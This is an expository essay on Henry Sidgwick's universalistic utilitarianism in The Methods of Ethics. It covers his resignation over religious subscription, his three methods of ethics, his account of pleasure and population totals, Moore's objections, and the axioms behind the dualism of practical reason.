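# Sidgwick's universalistic utilitarianism and the conflict between impartial morality and self-interest

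## Sidgwick, The Methods of Ethics, and the question he asked

Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) was an English moral philosopher who taught at Cambridge throughout his career. He stated classical utilitarianism, the moral theory that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill had made famous, more fully than anyone before him. In his version, which he called universalistic hedonism, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness for everyone it affects, and everyone's happiness counts equally. In *The Methods of Ethics* (first edition 1874, seventh 1907), Sidgwick accepted this standard, but he also thought it reasonable for a person to put their own happiness first. He found no argument that removed either conviction, and he called this conflict the dualism of practical reason (reasoning about what to do).

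### The fellowship and the book

Trinity College, Cambridge, made Sidgwick a fellow in 1859. Fellows had to subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's statement of doctrine, and during the 1860s Sidgwick stopped believing some of them, the virgin birth in particular. In *Sidgwick's Ethics*, Skelton (2025) describes his dilemma. A university gains from having people intelligent enough to doubt the Articles, but a doubter who subscribes to keep his place is being dishonest. Sidgwick could not use ordinary moral rules to weigh the gain against the dishonesty. He decided that the harm from the dishonesty outweighed the gain, and he resigned in 1869. He later said that he had done much of the thinking behind the *Methods* while struggling with this decision.

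By then Sidgwick already had a rough plan for the book. In 1867, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), he read a paper to a Cambridge discussion group that sorted systems of morality into four kinds: absolute right, make yourself noble, make yourself happy, and increase the general happiness. That year he also sent Mill a draft pamphlet on subscription. Mill replied that nobody had yet treated the exceptions to the duty of truth rationally and comprehensively, and urged him to take up that larger subject.

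Trinity soon rehired him in a lower-paid post that required no subscription, and in 1883 he became Knightbridge Professor of Moral Philosophy. He and his wife, Eleanor, helped found Newnham College for women. He also spent years on psychical research, partly in the hope of finding evidence relevant to his ethics.

Sidgwick revised the *Methods* through five editions and had reached page 276 of a sixth when he died. E. E. Constance Jones of Girton College oversaw the publication of the rest in 1901 and added to the preface an autobiographical note she had found among his lecture papers. Scholars cite the seventh edition, which is nearly a reprint of the sixth. Most of his changes were small, though he rewrote the ending of the first edition after critics attacked it. Book I covers preliminaries, Books II, III and IV cover egoism, intuitionism and utilitarianism in turn, and a short concluding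 chapter discusses how the three are related. Derek Parfit thought it the best book on ethics ever written, though Skelton concedes that even its admirers find long stretches of it dull.

### Methods, and why there are three

Sidgwick defines a method of ethics as any rational procedure by which we work out what an individual ought to do. He wanted this definition to solve a puzzle. People constantly ask why they should do what they see to be right, though they never ask why they should believe what they see to be true. A philosopher can reply that the question is futile, since any answer must appeal to some further principle of right conduct, about which one could ask the same question. Sidgwick thought this reply was correct as far as it went, but he still wondered why people keep asking.

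His explanation was that most people hold several principles at once and have never worked out how they are related. Someone who is told to keep a promise because promises bind may ask what good it will do, and, once shown the good, may ask what they will have to give up. Each answer settles the question from only one point of view. Sidgwick thought a philosopher could not leave the matter there, because he took it as a basic postulate of ethics that when two methods conflict, we must modify or reject one of them. His own book ends with two methods in conflict and no ground for rejecting either, so by the standard he set on its sixth page, he left its main task unfinished.

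A method of deciding what to do differs from the principle that ultimately justifies it. Suppose that God wills the greatest happiness of everyone and has arranged the world so that each person serves it best by looking after themselves. Someone who believed this would reason as an egoist from day to day, but the ultimate justification of their conduct would be utilitarian. Sidgwick remarks that some plausible assumption can connect almost any method with almost any ultimate reason, and he chose to classify by method.

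To keep the number of methods manageable he considered only those ends that people in general accept as rational ones. Many people sacrifice health and happiness to fame, for instance, but Sidgwick knew of nobody who maintained on reflection that fame is worth seeking for its own sake. Two ends survived the test, happiness and the perfection of human nature, and beside them stood the common belief that some rules bind us whatever the results. Happiness yields two methods, because a person may seek their own or everyone's. Perfection might have yielded two in the same way, except that no moralist, so far as he could find, had ever told anyone to give up some of their own virtue to increase another's. Since he took virtue to be the most valuable part of perfection, and expected its pursuit to coincide largely with obedience to moral rules, he treated the whole approach as a variety of intuitionism.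 That left three methods:

- Egoism (rational egoism, or egoistic hedonism): each person ought to seek their own greatest happiness over their whole life.
- Intuitionism: certain kinds of act, such as telling the truth and keeping promises, are right in themselves, and we can know this without working out all their consequences.
- Utilitarianism (universalistic hedonism): each person ought to do whatever produces the greatest happiness on the whole, counting everyone affected.

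Happiness here means the surplus of pleasure over pain, and hedonism is the view that pleasure alone is good in itself. An intuition is a judgement that a person apparently sees to be true without inferring it from anything else, though Sidgwick allowed that intuitions can be mistaken. He also used "intuitionism" in a wider sense, for any view on which our knowledge of first principles rests on intuition. In that sense he was an intuitionist himself, and he thought that egoists and utilitarians had to be intuitionists too.

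Skelton doubts that Sidgwick had good grounds for stopping at three methods. Suppose I can tell a bully a small lie about his suit, and the lift it gives him keeps him from spreading vicious lies about several other people. Giving up a little of my virtue to preserve much more of his seems reasonable, so a method that aims at the most perfection overall is at least conceivable. Sidgwick's neglect of views between egoism and utilitarianism is more damaging, because the book ends with a conflict between the two, and some readers will find both too extreme. He dismissed as arbitrary the idea that only the happiness of one's family or nation matters, but he did not discuss the much more attractive idea that everyone's happiness matters, though some people's has a stronger claim on me.

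### One "ought" for duty and for prudence

Sidgwick held that "ought", "right" and "reasonable", when we apply them to conduct, express a single notion too elementary to define. He reached this view largely by ruling out alternatives. If "truth ought to be spoken" reported only the speaker's feeling of approval, another person could report their disapproval by saying that truth ought not to be spoken. The two sentences would contradict each other, yet the facts they stated would be compatible. Sidgwick did not think anyone really held the view in this crude form. Its defenders would more likely say that the feeling is all a speaker can vouch for when challenged, as with "the air is sweet". He replied with the case of a habitually truthful man who becomes convinced by argument that telling the truth would be wrong in some peculiar situation. The man probably still feels reluctant to lie, but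 the feeling has changed because he no longer believes that lying here is really wrong.

After rejecting the rival accounts, Sidgwick holds that a judgement about what ought to be has two features. It is either true or mistaken, so if one person judges truly, every rational being who judges the matter truly must agree. It also gives a rational being some motive to act on it, though in human beings other motives are often stronger.

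The same notion appears in judgements about self-interest, and the rest of the argument depends on this. Sidgwick argued that most of us think a man irrational if he neglects his happiness merely because he does not care about it, which means that we think he ought to care. Advice about one's own happiness therefore differs from a doctor's advice to get up early, which lapses if the patient prefers ease to health. Kant called the doctor's kind of advice a hypothetical imperative, one that binds only those who have accepted the end.

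Kant argued that no one can have a duty to pursue their own happiness, because everyone inevitably wills it already. Sidgwick replied with an observation from Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop and moralist, that people give in to appetite even when they clearly see that it will damage their interests, just as they do when they see that it is wrong. An egoist can therefore use the word "ought" as meaningfully as anyone else.

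On Sidgwick's usage of "ought", the egoist and the utilitarian give contradictory answers to the same question, what one ought to do. If the word were specifically moral, the egoist would have no answer to that question, and self-interest would be a temptation that morality has to overcome. In a guide to the *Methods* discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, David Phillips contrasts this openness with the approaches of two later philosophers, G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross. Moore defined "right" as "cause of a good result", which made intuitionism in the narrow sense false by definition. Ross left egoism out of consideration because he thought it made no sense to speak of a duty to promote one's own happiness. Someone might still side with Ross and hold that the imprudent man is a fool but doesn't break the kind of "ought" that a liar breaks. But this would have to be argued, and Sidgwick's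 vocabulary has the merit of not settling it in advance.

### Two doctrines that share an end

Before Sidgwick, readers commonly thought egoistic and universalistic hedonism were closely related, or even the same doctrine. He had tried to separate them in his 1872 article *Pleasure and Desire*, and in the *Methods* he quotes statements of both from Bentham's memoirs. Bentham writes in one passage that the proper end of each individual's action is his own greatest happiness from that moment to the end of his life, and in another that the general happiness is the true standard of right and wrong.

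Sidgwick could see how the confusion arose. Egoists and utilitarians both judge acts as means to pleasure, and in a tolerably well-ordered society the two methods usually recommend the same conduct. Few people follow either consistently, and most find it easier to move along "a sort of diagonal" between them. Bentham added to the confusion by holding that every human being always aims at what seems to be his own greatest happiness. This is a form of psychological egoism, the factual claim that people only ever desire their own pleasure or interest. If he was right, showing someone what would serve the general happiness is useless unless they are also persuaded that it would serve their own, so a practical utilitarian must make both arguments. Mill went further and tried to derive the duty to seek other people's happiness from the fact that each person seeks their own.

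Sidgwick thought utilitarianism was closer to intuitionism than to egoism. In the seventeenth century, after Thomas Hobbes based morality on self-interest, Richard Cumberland defended ordinary morality against him by describing its rules as means to the common good. Samuel Clarke, a thoroughgoing intuitionist, quoted Cumberland with approval. Intuitionists and utilitarians were then allies against egoism. Utilitarianism is also further from egoism in its practical demands than common morality is. The ordinary rules leave people free to pursue their own happiness within certain limits, whereas a utilitarian must always be ready to give it up for a greater good elsewhere. Sidgwick thought critics who called utilitarianism "base and grovelling" were confusing it with egoism. He found it more plausible to complain that the theory asks too much.

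### From Mill to Kant to Butler

The autobiographical note in the sixth edition shows that Sidgwick had once shared the confusion. As an undergraduate he had to study William Whewell's *Elements of Morality*, which left him with the impression that intuitionists were hopelessly loose in their definitions and axioms. He found Mill a relief, liking the frankness of the claim that everyone seeks their own happiness and finding moral inspiration in the claim that everyone ought to seek the general happiness. Because Mill used the words "pleasure" and "happiness" for both, Sidgwick took some time to notice how badly the two claims fitted together. When he had doubts, he was inclined to throw them off by "a generous resolution".

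Sidgwick came to think that a resolution might be enough in practice but could not be final for philosophy. So he examined how far a person's interest coincides with their duty, and concluded, slowly and reluctantly, that experience of this world does not show them to coincide completely. Some choices therefore require a sacrifice, and he wanted to know why he should make it. He imagined putting a dilemma to Mill: either the sacrifice is for my own happiness or it is not, and if it is not, why should I make it? Mill's praise of heroism did not help, since a hero who acts from blind habit cannot answer that question. Sidgwick decided that he must somehow see that it was right to give up his happiness for the good of the whole of which he was a part. No fact about what people desire could show him this, so although he was a disciple of Mill, he needed an intuition.

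Sidgwick went back to Kant and took from him the principle that if an act is right for me, it is right for anyone else in similar circumstances. He never gave this principle up, but he soon saw that it did not resolve his difficulty, because an egoist can accept it. The egoist admits that anyone else who has to choose between his own happiness and the general happiness should also prefer his own. As a spectator, the egoist might like the other man to sacrifice himself, but he does not expect it, any more than he would do it himself in that position. Sidgwick could not refute this reasoning.

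O'Neill (2001), in *Sidgwick on Practical Reason*, objects that Sidgwick borrowed only a thin version of Kant. The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment requires only consistency, while Kant's own test makes the stronger demand that an agent be able to will that everyone act on a principle. Her point limits what Sidgwick's failure proves, because the egoist satisfies the rule of consistency, but whether he would pass Kant's full test remains open. She does not claim to show that he would fail it, and she allows that Kant's account may itself fail.

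Sidgwick found unexpected support in Butler. He had known him as a defender of the authority of conscience, but on rereading the sermons he was surprised to find that Butler put reasonable self-love beside conscience as one of two "chief or superior principles in the nature of man". Butler also persuaded him to give up psychological egoism and admit that people desire things other than their own pleasure. Then, with Aristotle's *Ethics* as his model, Sidgwick set out to state the morality of his own society carefully and see whether it contained any further intuitions. This work became the greater part of Book III, which he wrote first. He found no intuitions there as clear as the Kantian maxim and the principle that one ought to aim at the general happiness, and he repeatedly noticed that the accepted rules tended to promote that happiness. He was, he says, "a Utilitarian again, but on an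 Intuitional basis". The opposition between intuitionists and utilitarians had turned out to be a misunderstanding, but the conflict between a person's interest and either kind of morality remained.

### Is the book a defence of utilitarianism?

Most readers have assumed that Sidgwick wrote the *Methods* to defend utilitarianism. Schneewind (1992), in *Sidgwick and the Cambridge moralists*, allows that Sidgwick called himself a utilitarian and that his contemporaries took him for one, but points out that he never described the book as a defence or restatement of the theory. In the first preface, Sidgwick said he would expound and criticise each method from a neutral position. By the second edition he was complaining that one reviewer had taken the suppression of egoism for his main object, and that another, F. H. Bradley, had written a pamphlet in the belief that he was trying to demonstrate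 universalistic hedonism. In an earlier book (1977), Schneewind had argued at length that we should read the *Methods* in a way that fits Sidgwick's account of it, as a comparison of the ways of reasoning already present in common moral thought.

Sidgwick was not completely neutral. Skelton notes that he argues in detail against intuitionism in the narrow sense and in favour of utilitarianism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a reply to one critic in which he speaks of the "Rational Utilitarianism to which I ultimately endeavor to lead my reader". That remark is hard to reconcile with a purely comparative book. Schneewind's caution applies best to utilitarianism and egoism, the two methods that matter most here. Sidgwick declined to choose between them, and in the second preface he told his critics that he was no more strongly convinced that it is reasonable to aim at the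 general happiness than that it is reasonable to aim at one's own.

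## What universalistic utilitarianism requires

Book IV of the *Methods* opens by defining the objectively right act in any given circumstances as the one, among those open to the agent, that will produce "the greatest amount of happiness on the whole", counting everyone whose happiness it affects. Sidgwick at first used Bentham's longer phrase, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", but in the second edition he dropped the last four words, as Bentham himself had eventually advised. The longer phrase refers to both the amount of happiness and the number of people who enjoy it, and these can conflict. An act that pleases most people slightly can still lower the total if it hurts the rest badly.

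The definition is also stricter than Bentham's or Mill's. Both judged acts by their tendency to promote happiness, as Skelton notes in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* (2019). A doctor who chooses the treatment that usually works may lose a patient whom a less promising drug would have saved. The choice tended to promote happiness, but it was objectively wrong on Sidgwick's definition. An act that does some good is also wrong if another act would have done more.

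Sidgwick distinguished his standard from other doctrines called "utilitarianism". It is neither egoistic hedonism, which concerns only the agent's own happiness, nor psychological egoism, which concerns only what people in fact desire. It is also independent of the theory that moral feelings grew by association out of experiences of pleasure and pain. An intuitionist can accept that theory and still hold that these feelings now have authority over the desires they came from, and an egoist can accept it and indulge the feelings only as far as they make him happy. Sidgwick's standard determines which acts are right but leaves open which motives people should act from.

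### What pleasure is

A surplus of pleasure over pain makes sense only if we can measure pleasures and pains against each other. Sidgwick thought the existing definitions of pleasure were unfit for this. Herbert Spencer had defined it as a feeling that we seek to bring into consciousness and keep there, and Alexander Bain had equated pleasure and pain with motive power. Sidgwick objected that a feeling can move us more than its pleasantness or painfulness warrants. Exciting pleasures often do this, and people struggle to escape being tickled though it is hardly painful. He also found no single quality, comparable to sweetness, shared by bodily enjoyments and the subtlest intellectual ones. He found only that the person having the feeling takes it to be desirable. So he defined a pleasure as any feeling that seems desirable, at least implicitly, to the person having it, when they judge it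 only as a feeling and leave aside its causes and effects.

This definition makes each person the final judge of how pleasant their present feeling is, though they can still be wrong when they compare it with feelings they only remember or imagine. It also rules out Mill's doctrine that some pleasures are better in kind than others, regardless of amount. When someone prefers a nobler pleasure to a greater one, Sidgwick says, they really prefer something in the circumstances of the feeling, such as its connection with knowledge or virtue. Skelton illustrates a difficulty with this view by comparing a human life full of achievement and friendship with that of a primitive creature that has only simple bodily pleasures but lives enormously long. If the creature's pleasures add up to more, anyone who measures pleasure only by quantity has to call its life the better one.

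Sidgwick adds pleasures up by placing them on a scale with a neutral point, the "hedonistic zero". Pain counts as negative pleasure, and intensity trades off against duration, so a mild pleasure that lasts long enough equals a brief intense one. The psychologist Edmund Gurney thought some torture so extreme that no amount of moderate pain could equal it. Sidgwick answered that even very cautious people do not accept unlimited moderate pain to avoid the smallest extra risk of agony, as they would if Gurney were right.

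T. H. Green, an Oxford philosopher and a friend of Sidgwick's, attacked the idea of a sum of pleasures. He argued that pleasant feelings cannot be added, since each is over before the next begins. Sidgwick pointed out that the same is true of hours and days, which we add all the time. Green also held that we cannot conceive of pleasure apart from the conditions that produce it. Sidgwick agreed that the pleasure of watching a tragedy comes with different thoughts from the pleasure of watching a farce, but he could still tell which he would enjoy more. These replies are good, but they show only that a sum of pleasures is intelligible, not that anyone can calculate it accurately. Sidgwick devoted much of Book II to the ways in which such estimates go wrong.

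Sidgwick's definition of pleasure has caused more lasting trouble. He sometimes writes as if pleasure simply were desirable feeling, and since by "good" he means "desirable", the claim that pleasure is good would then mean only that desirable feeling is desirable. Skelton explains in *Review of David Phillips, Sidgwick's The Methods of Ethics* that the problem does not arise if pleasure is feeling that *seems* desirable to the person who has it, because such a feeling might not be desirable. A Stoic who denies that pleasure is good may then be mistaken, but he has not misunderstood the word. One version of the definition mentions only feelings that "intelligent beings" apprehend as desirable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this would leave out too many creatures. A mouse presumably enjoys its food without judging that anything is desirable, and Sidgwick needs its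 enjoyment to count.

Feldman (2012), in *On the intrinsic value of pleasures*, treats Sidgwick as a source of one of the most influential current views, that any sort of feeling can be a pleasure if the person has the right attitude to it. Roger Crisp, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks Sidgwick gave up too early on finding a quality common to all pleasures. Pleasures might all feel enjoyable in different ways, just as red and blue look different but are both colours. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defended Sidgwick's hedonism in a 2014 book, have since conceded that Crisp may be right. They add that if pleasure is just one kind of feeling, as sweetness is one kind of taste, a hedonist has to explain why that feeling is good for someone who does not want it.

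### Whose happiness counts

Universalistic utilitarianism counts the pleasure and pain of every being that can feel them, including animals. Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. He admitted that comparing an animal's pain with a person's is harder than comparing two people's, but anyone who thinks animal suffering matters faces this difficulty.

Many people would not go as far as Sidgwick in counting animals' pleasures. Skelton starts from a case of T. M. Scanlon's, in which a man called Jones is receiving painful shocks in a television transmission room during a World Cup match. Freeing him would mean interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes and disappointing millions of viewers. Many readers think we should free Jones but feel that the viewers' enjoyment is at least some reason to wait. Skelton then replaces the viewers with a vast number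 of very primitive animals, whose pleasures add up to far more than Jones's pain. He expects most people to see no reason at all to leave Jones there. Sidgwick would have to treat this reaction as a prejudice. His view is more plausible when applied to animals' pain, since few people today would accept Kant's claim that cruelty to animals is wrong only because it makes us more likely to mistreat human beings.

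Sidgwick argues that future people count as much as living ones, because the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. He grants that we are less certain how our acts will affect future people, or whether they will exist.

### Totals, averages and ties

Our acts also affect how many people there will be. Sidgwick assumed that most lives contain more pleasure than pain, on the ground that nearly everyone treats death as one of the worst evils. If so, adding people without lowering anyone's happiness is an improvement. This leaves open whether a larger population is better when it would be less happy on average.

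Sidgwick's rule is to maximize the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. If a policy would lead to a population of 150 people with 8 units of happiness each, instead of 100 with 10 each, the policy is right because it raises the total from 1,000 to 1,200. The 50 additional people enjoy 400 units between them, while the original 100 lose only 200. Further growth is not always better, since 200 people with 5.5 units each would have only 1,100 in total. Malthusian economists had often assumed that the best population is the one with the highest average happiness, and Sidgwick believed that nobody had formally raised the question before.

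Sidgwick noticed that his conclusion looks slightly absurd, but he attributed this to its false air of precision. He replied that real estimates are bound to be rough, and that they will be less rough if we keep the exact calculation in mind. A worse difficulty is that the rule sets no limit on how far the average may fall. A million people with 0.002 units each would have a total of 2,000, which is more than any population above. Derek Parfit later called this sort of result the "repugnant conclusion", and it remains a leading objection to judging populations by their totals.

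Sidgwick uses equality only to choose between plans that produce the same total happiness. In Skelton's example, one plan gives three people 6 units of happiness each, and another gives them 14, 2 and 2. Both plans total 18, so Sidgwick would choose the equal one. If the largest share rises from 14 to 15, the unequal plan totals 19 and becomes the right choice. Exact ties must be very rare, but Sidgwick thought the rule mattered in practice because our estimates are often too vague to show which total is larger. He added that the rule applies to shares of happiness, not to the means to it, so a sum of money should go to whoever would gain the most happiness from it.

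The tie-break fits awkwardly with the rest of Sidgwick's theory. He supports it with Bentham's formula, "everybody to count for one, and nobody for more than one", but Skelton doubts that the formula favours equality. Someone who adds up the units has counted everybody once under both plans. Sidgwick also criticises common-sense morality because its rules need another principle to complete them, but his own standard needs one here. Skelton suggests on Sidgwick's behalf that inequality tends to cause unhappiness. But if the figures are complete, they already include any resentment that the unequal plan would cause. If they are only guesses, the equal plan may have the higher expected total, in which case equality is no longer a separate principle. Moore treats ties more simply, holding that when two acts are equally good and nothing is better, either is right.

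### The argument that only happiness is good

Universalistic utilitarianism assumes that happiness is the only thing good in itself. Sidgwick took it to be self-evident that we should promote good impartially, but this principle of benevolence doesn't specify what is good. Mill had tried to prove that people desire nothing except happiness. Sidgwick rejected that claim, so he needed another argument that happiness is the only good. In chapter xiv of Book III, he argues for this by eliminating the other candidates.

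Sidgwick begins with virtue. To aim at virtue, we have to know which conduct is virtuous, and he had argued through most of Book III that we cannot learn this from ordinary moral rules without appealing to some further good. We distinguish courage from foolhardiness partly by asking whether the danger is worth facing. Wisdom is insight into what is good, and benevolence is doing good to others, so it would be circular to say that this good is wisdom and benevolence. Speaking of virtuous character instead of virtuous conduct does not help, because a disposition is only a tendency to act and feel in certain ways, and its value lies in those acts and feelings or in what they lead to.

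A defender of virtue might fall back on the good will, the resolve to do whatever one judges to be right. This avoids the circle, since one can have the resolve without knowing what is right. But Sidgwick thought it absurd to tell a conscientious person that nothing matters except being conscientious. Fanatics can be sincere, and we still condemn what they do because of the misery it causes.

Sidgwick then argues that whatever is ultimately good must be a kind of consciousness. Bodily processes keep us alive, but considered only as movements of matter they are neither good nor bad. Mere survival is not good either. He says he would think it simply bad to preserve life if all of it were as undesirable as some stretches have been. A martyr may be right to endure torture, but hardly anyone today would call the hours of torture good in themselves for him.

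One could accept all this and still value things other than pleasure. Some people, for example, would rather know a painful truth than believe a comfortable fiction. Sidgwick argues that they prefer a relation between their minds and the facts, not a state of consciousness. If one of them later learned that the supposed truth was false, he would think he had chosen badly, although the experience he had chosen would have been the same. The same goes for people who choose freedom, beauty or virtue over pleasure. Sidgwick therefore narrows the choice to two views: either happiness alone is good, or these relations between a mind and the world are good as well.

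Sidgwick asks readers to judge for themselves, in what Butler called "a cool hour", whether anything besides pleasure is good for its own sake. When he separates knowledge or freedom from the feelings that go with it, it no longer seems to him worth having for its own sake. He then appeals to what people generally approve of. They admire science roughly in proportion to how useful they expect it to be, and they begin to doubt the pursuit of virtue when it becomes fanatical and makes people miserable. He admits that most people dislike the idea that pleasure is the only good, but he thinks he can explain why. The word "pleasure" suggests the coarser kinds, and talk of happiness as the goal suggests selfishness. People also tend to enjoy life more if they care about truth or beauty for their own sake, so it is useful for them to believe that these things matter independently.

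His last consideration is practical. We constantly have to decide how much pain is worth causing for the sake of knowledge, as in the Victorian dispute over experiments on live animals. Someone who thinks knowledge and happiness are both good needs a way to weigh one against the other, and the only systematic way Sidgwick could find was to measure both in happiness.

### Objections to hedonism

In his review of Phillips, Skelton says the argument of this chapter "is a mess". Part of the problem is that Sidgwick argues against different opponents at different points. In *Sidgwick on Virtue*, Shaver (2008) distinguishes Sidgwick's argument against the view that virtue is the only good from his argument against the view that it is one good among several. The charge of circularity applies only to the first view. Against the second, Sidgwick has to show that virtue is valuable as an end only because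 of the feelings or consciousness that accompany it.

Thomas Hurka defends the moderate view in *Virtue as Loving the Good* (2009). He takes virtue to be the love of what is good. If pleasure and knowledge are good, then caring about them for their own sake is a further good. This seems to answer the argument from circularity, because we can say what the first goods are without mentioning virtue. A hedonist can still deny that loving the good adds any value beyond the happiness it brings.

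In the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore complained that Sidgwick had put the cool-hour question unfairly. Sidgwick takes the pleasure away from knowledge, finds nothing of value left, and concludes that the pleasure had supplied all the value. Moore replied that a whole may be worth more than the sum of its parts. Knowledge without enjoyment may be worthless, yet enjoying knowledge may be much better than getting the same amount of pleasure from something trivial. Skelton offers two replies for the hedonist. The first is that it is mysterious how things with little or no value could produce great value when combined. The second is that enjoying knowledge may simply be a new and more intense pleasure. The second reply misses Moore's point, because his claim is about cases where the amount of pleasure is the same.

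Moore also objected that if people value knowledge roughly in proportion to the pleasure it produces, this shows only that the two are correlated. He also denied that philosophers may assume the truth about value to be tidy. This is a fair answer to Sidgwick's demand for a single measure, especially since, as Skelton observes, Sidgwick admits that our comparisons of pleasures are very rough. Hedonists therefore have to rely on judgement too. In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, Crisp (2016) thinks that Sidgwick did not give utilitarianism the advantage even over Ross's theory, which has several independent moral principles, and that both remain in contention.

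Sidgwick claimed, in a passage that *Hedonism* quotes, that no one would think it rational to produce beauty that nobody could ever contemplate. Moore replied that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if no one ever saw either, but he later dropped this argument and held that nothing is good unless it includes some feeling. His later view is much closer to Sidgwick's, though it still allows for goods that contain more than feeling. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" also suggests that there are such goods. The machine would give its user any experiences they liked while they lay unconscious of the real world, yet many people would refuse to plug in for life, even if they expected to enjoy it more. The hedonist's best reply is the one Sidgwick gave about truth and freedom, that people who care about such things usually live happier lives, so we should expect them to go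 on caring even in an imaginary case where it does not make them happier. This explains how the intuition could be mistaken without showing that it is. Sidgwick has made hedonism a serious option, but his argument does not refute those who think other things are good too.

### Why the conflict does not depend on hedonism

Rejecting hedonism would not by itself solve Sidgwick's problem. Suppose knowledge is good in itself. A scholar may have to choose between her own research and a teaching post where she would learn little but help many others learn a great deal. If she takes the post, she gives up some of her own good for a greater good to others, and she can still ask why she should. Sidgwick stated both principles, to seek one's own good on the whole and to seek others' good no less, before he argued that good means happiness. Phillips, in Skelton's account, accordingly describes the dualism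 as a conflict between universal good and one's own good. Moore rejected hedonism but still had to answer an egoist who says that it can never be our duty to sacrifice our own good to the general good. By the time of his *Ethics*, he admitted that he could not prove this egoist wrong, though he thought the egoist's view self-evidently false.

The conflict between morality and self-interest would disappear if virtue were so large a part of a person's good that no one could lose by acting rightly. Greek moralists sometimes spoke as if a hero who gave up a happy life for a painful death had done what was good for himself. Sidgwick thought this view came partly from confusing what is reasonable for a man who considers only his own existence with what is reasonable from the standpoint of a larger whole. He thought it also reflected a deep-rooted faith that the two could not ultimately conflict.

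## The argument for impartial benevolence from self-evident principles

Sidgwick argues for impartial morality in Book III, chapter xiii, of the *Methods*. He has already examined the rules of common-sense morality, such as truth-telling and promise-keeping, and found no axiom among them, by which he means a moral principle that we can see to be true on reflection, without inferring it from another. He now asks whether a closer look at our moral thinking would reveal any real axioms. He thinks a philosopher's job is to tell people what they ought to think, even when they think otherwise, though he admits that readers will reject a system whose conclusions flagrantly contradict common opinion.

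Some principles seem certain only because they are tautologies. Acting rationally just means doing what one sees to be right, so "It is right to act rationally" gives no useful advice. "Give every man his own" is equally empty if a man's own is whatever he ought to have. Sidgwick found much circular reasoning of this kind in Greek ethics. The Stoics, for example, held that we should live according to nature and that reason naturally governs human beings, but one of their answers to the question of what reason commands was that we should live according to nature.

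### Four tests for an axiom

Two chapters earlier, Sidgwick set out four conditions that an apparently self-evident proposition must meet before we can be as certain of it as possible:

- Its terms must be clear and precise.
- It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection.
- It must be consistent with everything else we accept as self-evident.
- Nobody may deny it whose judgement we have as much reason to trust as our own.

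The test of reflection guards against strong feelings and old habits, which are easily mistaken for insight. Sidgwick's example is etiquette. People often see at a glance what is polite, as clearly as they see what is right, and it takes some thought to realise that the only authority behind the rules of politeness is custom. Sidgwick's wording of this test is puzzling, because if reflection could establish that a proposition is self-evident, the other three tests would be unnecessary. Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, suggests that reflection establishes only that the proposition really seems self-evident to us. We may still find that it is false, because it contradicts another intuition or because other people reject it.

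Sidgwick includes the last test because the truth must be the same for everyone. If you deny what I affirm, one of us is wrong, and if I have no more reason to suspect your judgement than mine, I should be neutral for the time being. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, points out that on this view disagreement counts against an intuition, but agreement does not count in its favour. Sidgwick thought that the ordinary moral rules could not pass all four tests, because people agree on them only while they are vague.

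### Equity and Prudence

Sidgwick obtains the axiom of Equity by comparing the members of a class. If a kind of conduct is right for me and wrong for you, our natures or circumstances must differ in some way beyond our being two people. The same goes for how others ought to treat us. The popular version of this idea is the Golden Rule, which Sidgwick thought imprecise. Wanting help with a crime does not give someone a duty to help other criminals. Nor should we always treat people as they may rightly treat us, since a parent may send a child to bed but the child may not send the parent. Sidgwick therefore states the axiom negatively: it cannot be right for A to treat B in a way that would be wrong for B to treat A, merely because they are two different individuals.

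By itself, equity does little more than put the burden of proof on anyone who treats someone else in a way he would complain about if it were done to him. A judge who applies the law without favouritism respects this principle, but the principle does not determine which laws there should be. It is essentially the principle Sidgwick had taken from Kant, and an egoist can accept it.

Sidgwick reaches the axiom of Prudence by comparing the parts of a single life. "One ought to aim at one's own good" may be another empty principle, since "good" can mean "what one ought to aim at". But the idea of a person's good on the whole adds that a good counts neither more nor less because it comes later. It may still be reasonable to prefer a present good because it is more certain, or to care more about a week ten years from now because one will then have better means of enjoying it. But it is irrational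 to take one unit of happiness today over three equally certain units next year. The axiom applies equally if a person's good consists of knowledge or virtue instead of happiness.

Hurka mentions a case of Derek Parfit's that seems to count against the axiom of Prudence. A patient with temporary amnesia learns that he either had hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have a brief, much less painful operation later today. He will hope that he had the surgery yesterday, which seems reasonable even though it means more pain in his life as a whole. A defender of Prudence could limit the axiom to goods and evils that we can still affect. This would preserve its practical use, but Sidgwick worded it more broadly, as a rule about how much regard to have for any moment compared with any other.

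Scholars also disagree about whether Prudence requires people to seek their own good at all. Skelton (2008), in *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions*, thinks it only forbids caring more about one time than another, so a utilitarian can accept it as easily as an egoist. Hurka replies that Sidgwick later restated it as a precept to seek one's own good on the whole, and that a rule that only forbade favouring the present would hardly count as prudence. Sidgwick's revisions partly support Skelton. In the third and fourth editions he called the axiom the principle on which rational egoism rests, but in the final edition he said only that rational egoism implies it. On either reading, Prudence matters to the argument for benevolence mainly as a model for the next step.

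### From one life to all lives

We form the idea of a person's good on the whole by comparing and adding up the goods of different times. Sidgwick says that we form the idea of universal good in the same way, from the goods of all human beings, or of all sentient ones. He then makes two claims that he finds self-evident. The first is that no individual's good is more important than any other's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there are special grounds for thinking that more good is likely to result in one case than in the other. The second is that "as a rational being I am bound to aim at good generally", as far as I can attain it, and not merely at some part of it.

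Sidgwick deduces from these claims the maxim of Rational Benevolence, that each of us is morally bound to regard any other individual's good as much as our own, except where we judge it to be less, or less certainly knowable or attainable by us. Suppose I can either gain 5 units of good for myself or give a stranger 8. If I am equally sure of both, I should give the stranger the 8. If my attempt to help has only an even chance of success, its expected value is 4, and I may keep the 5.

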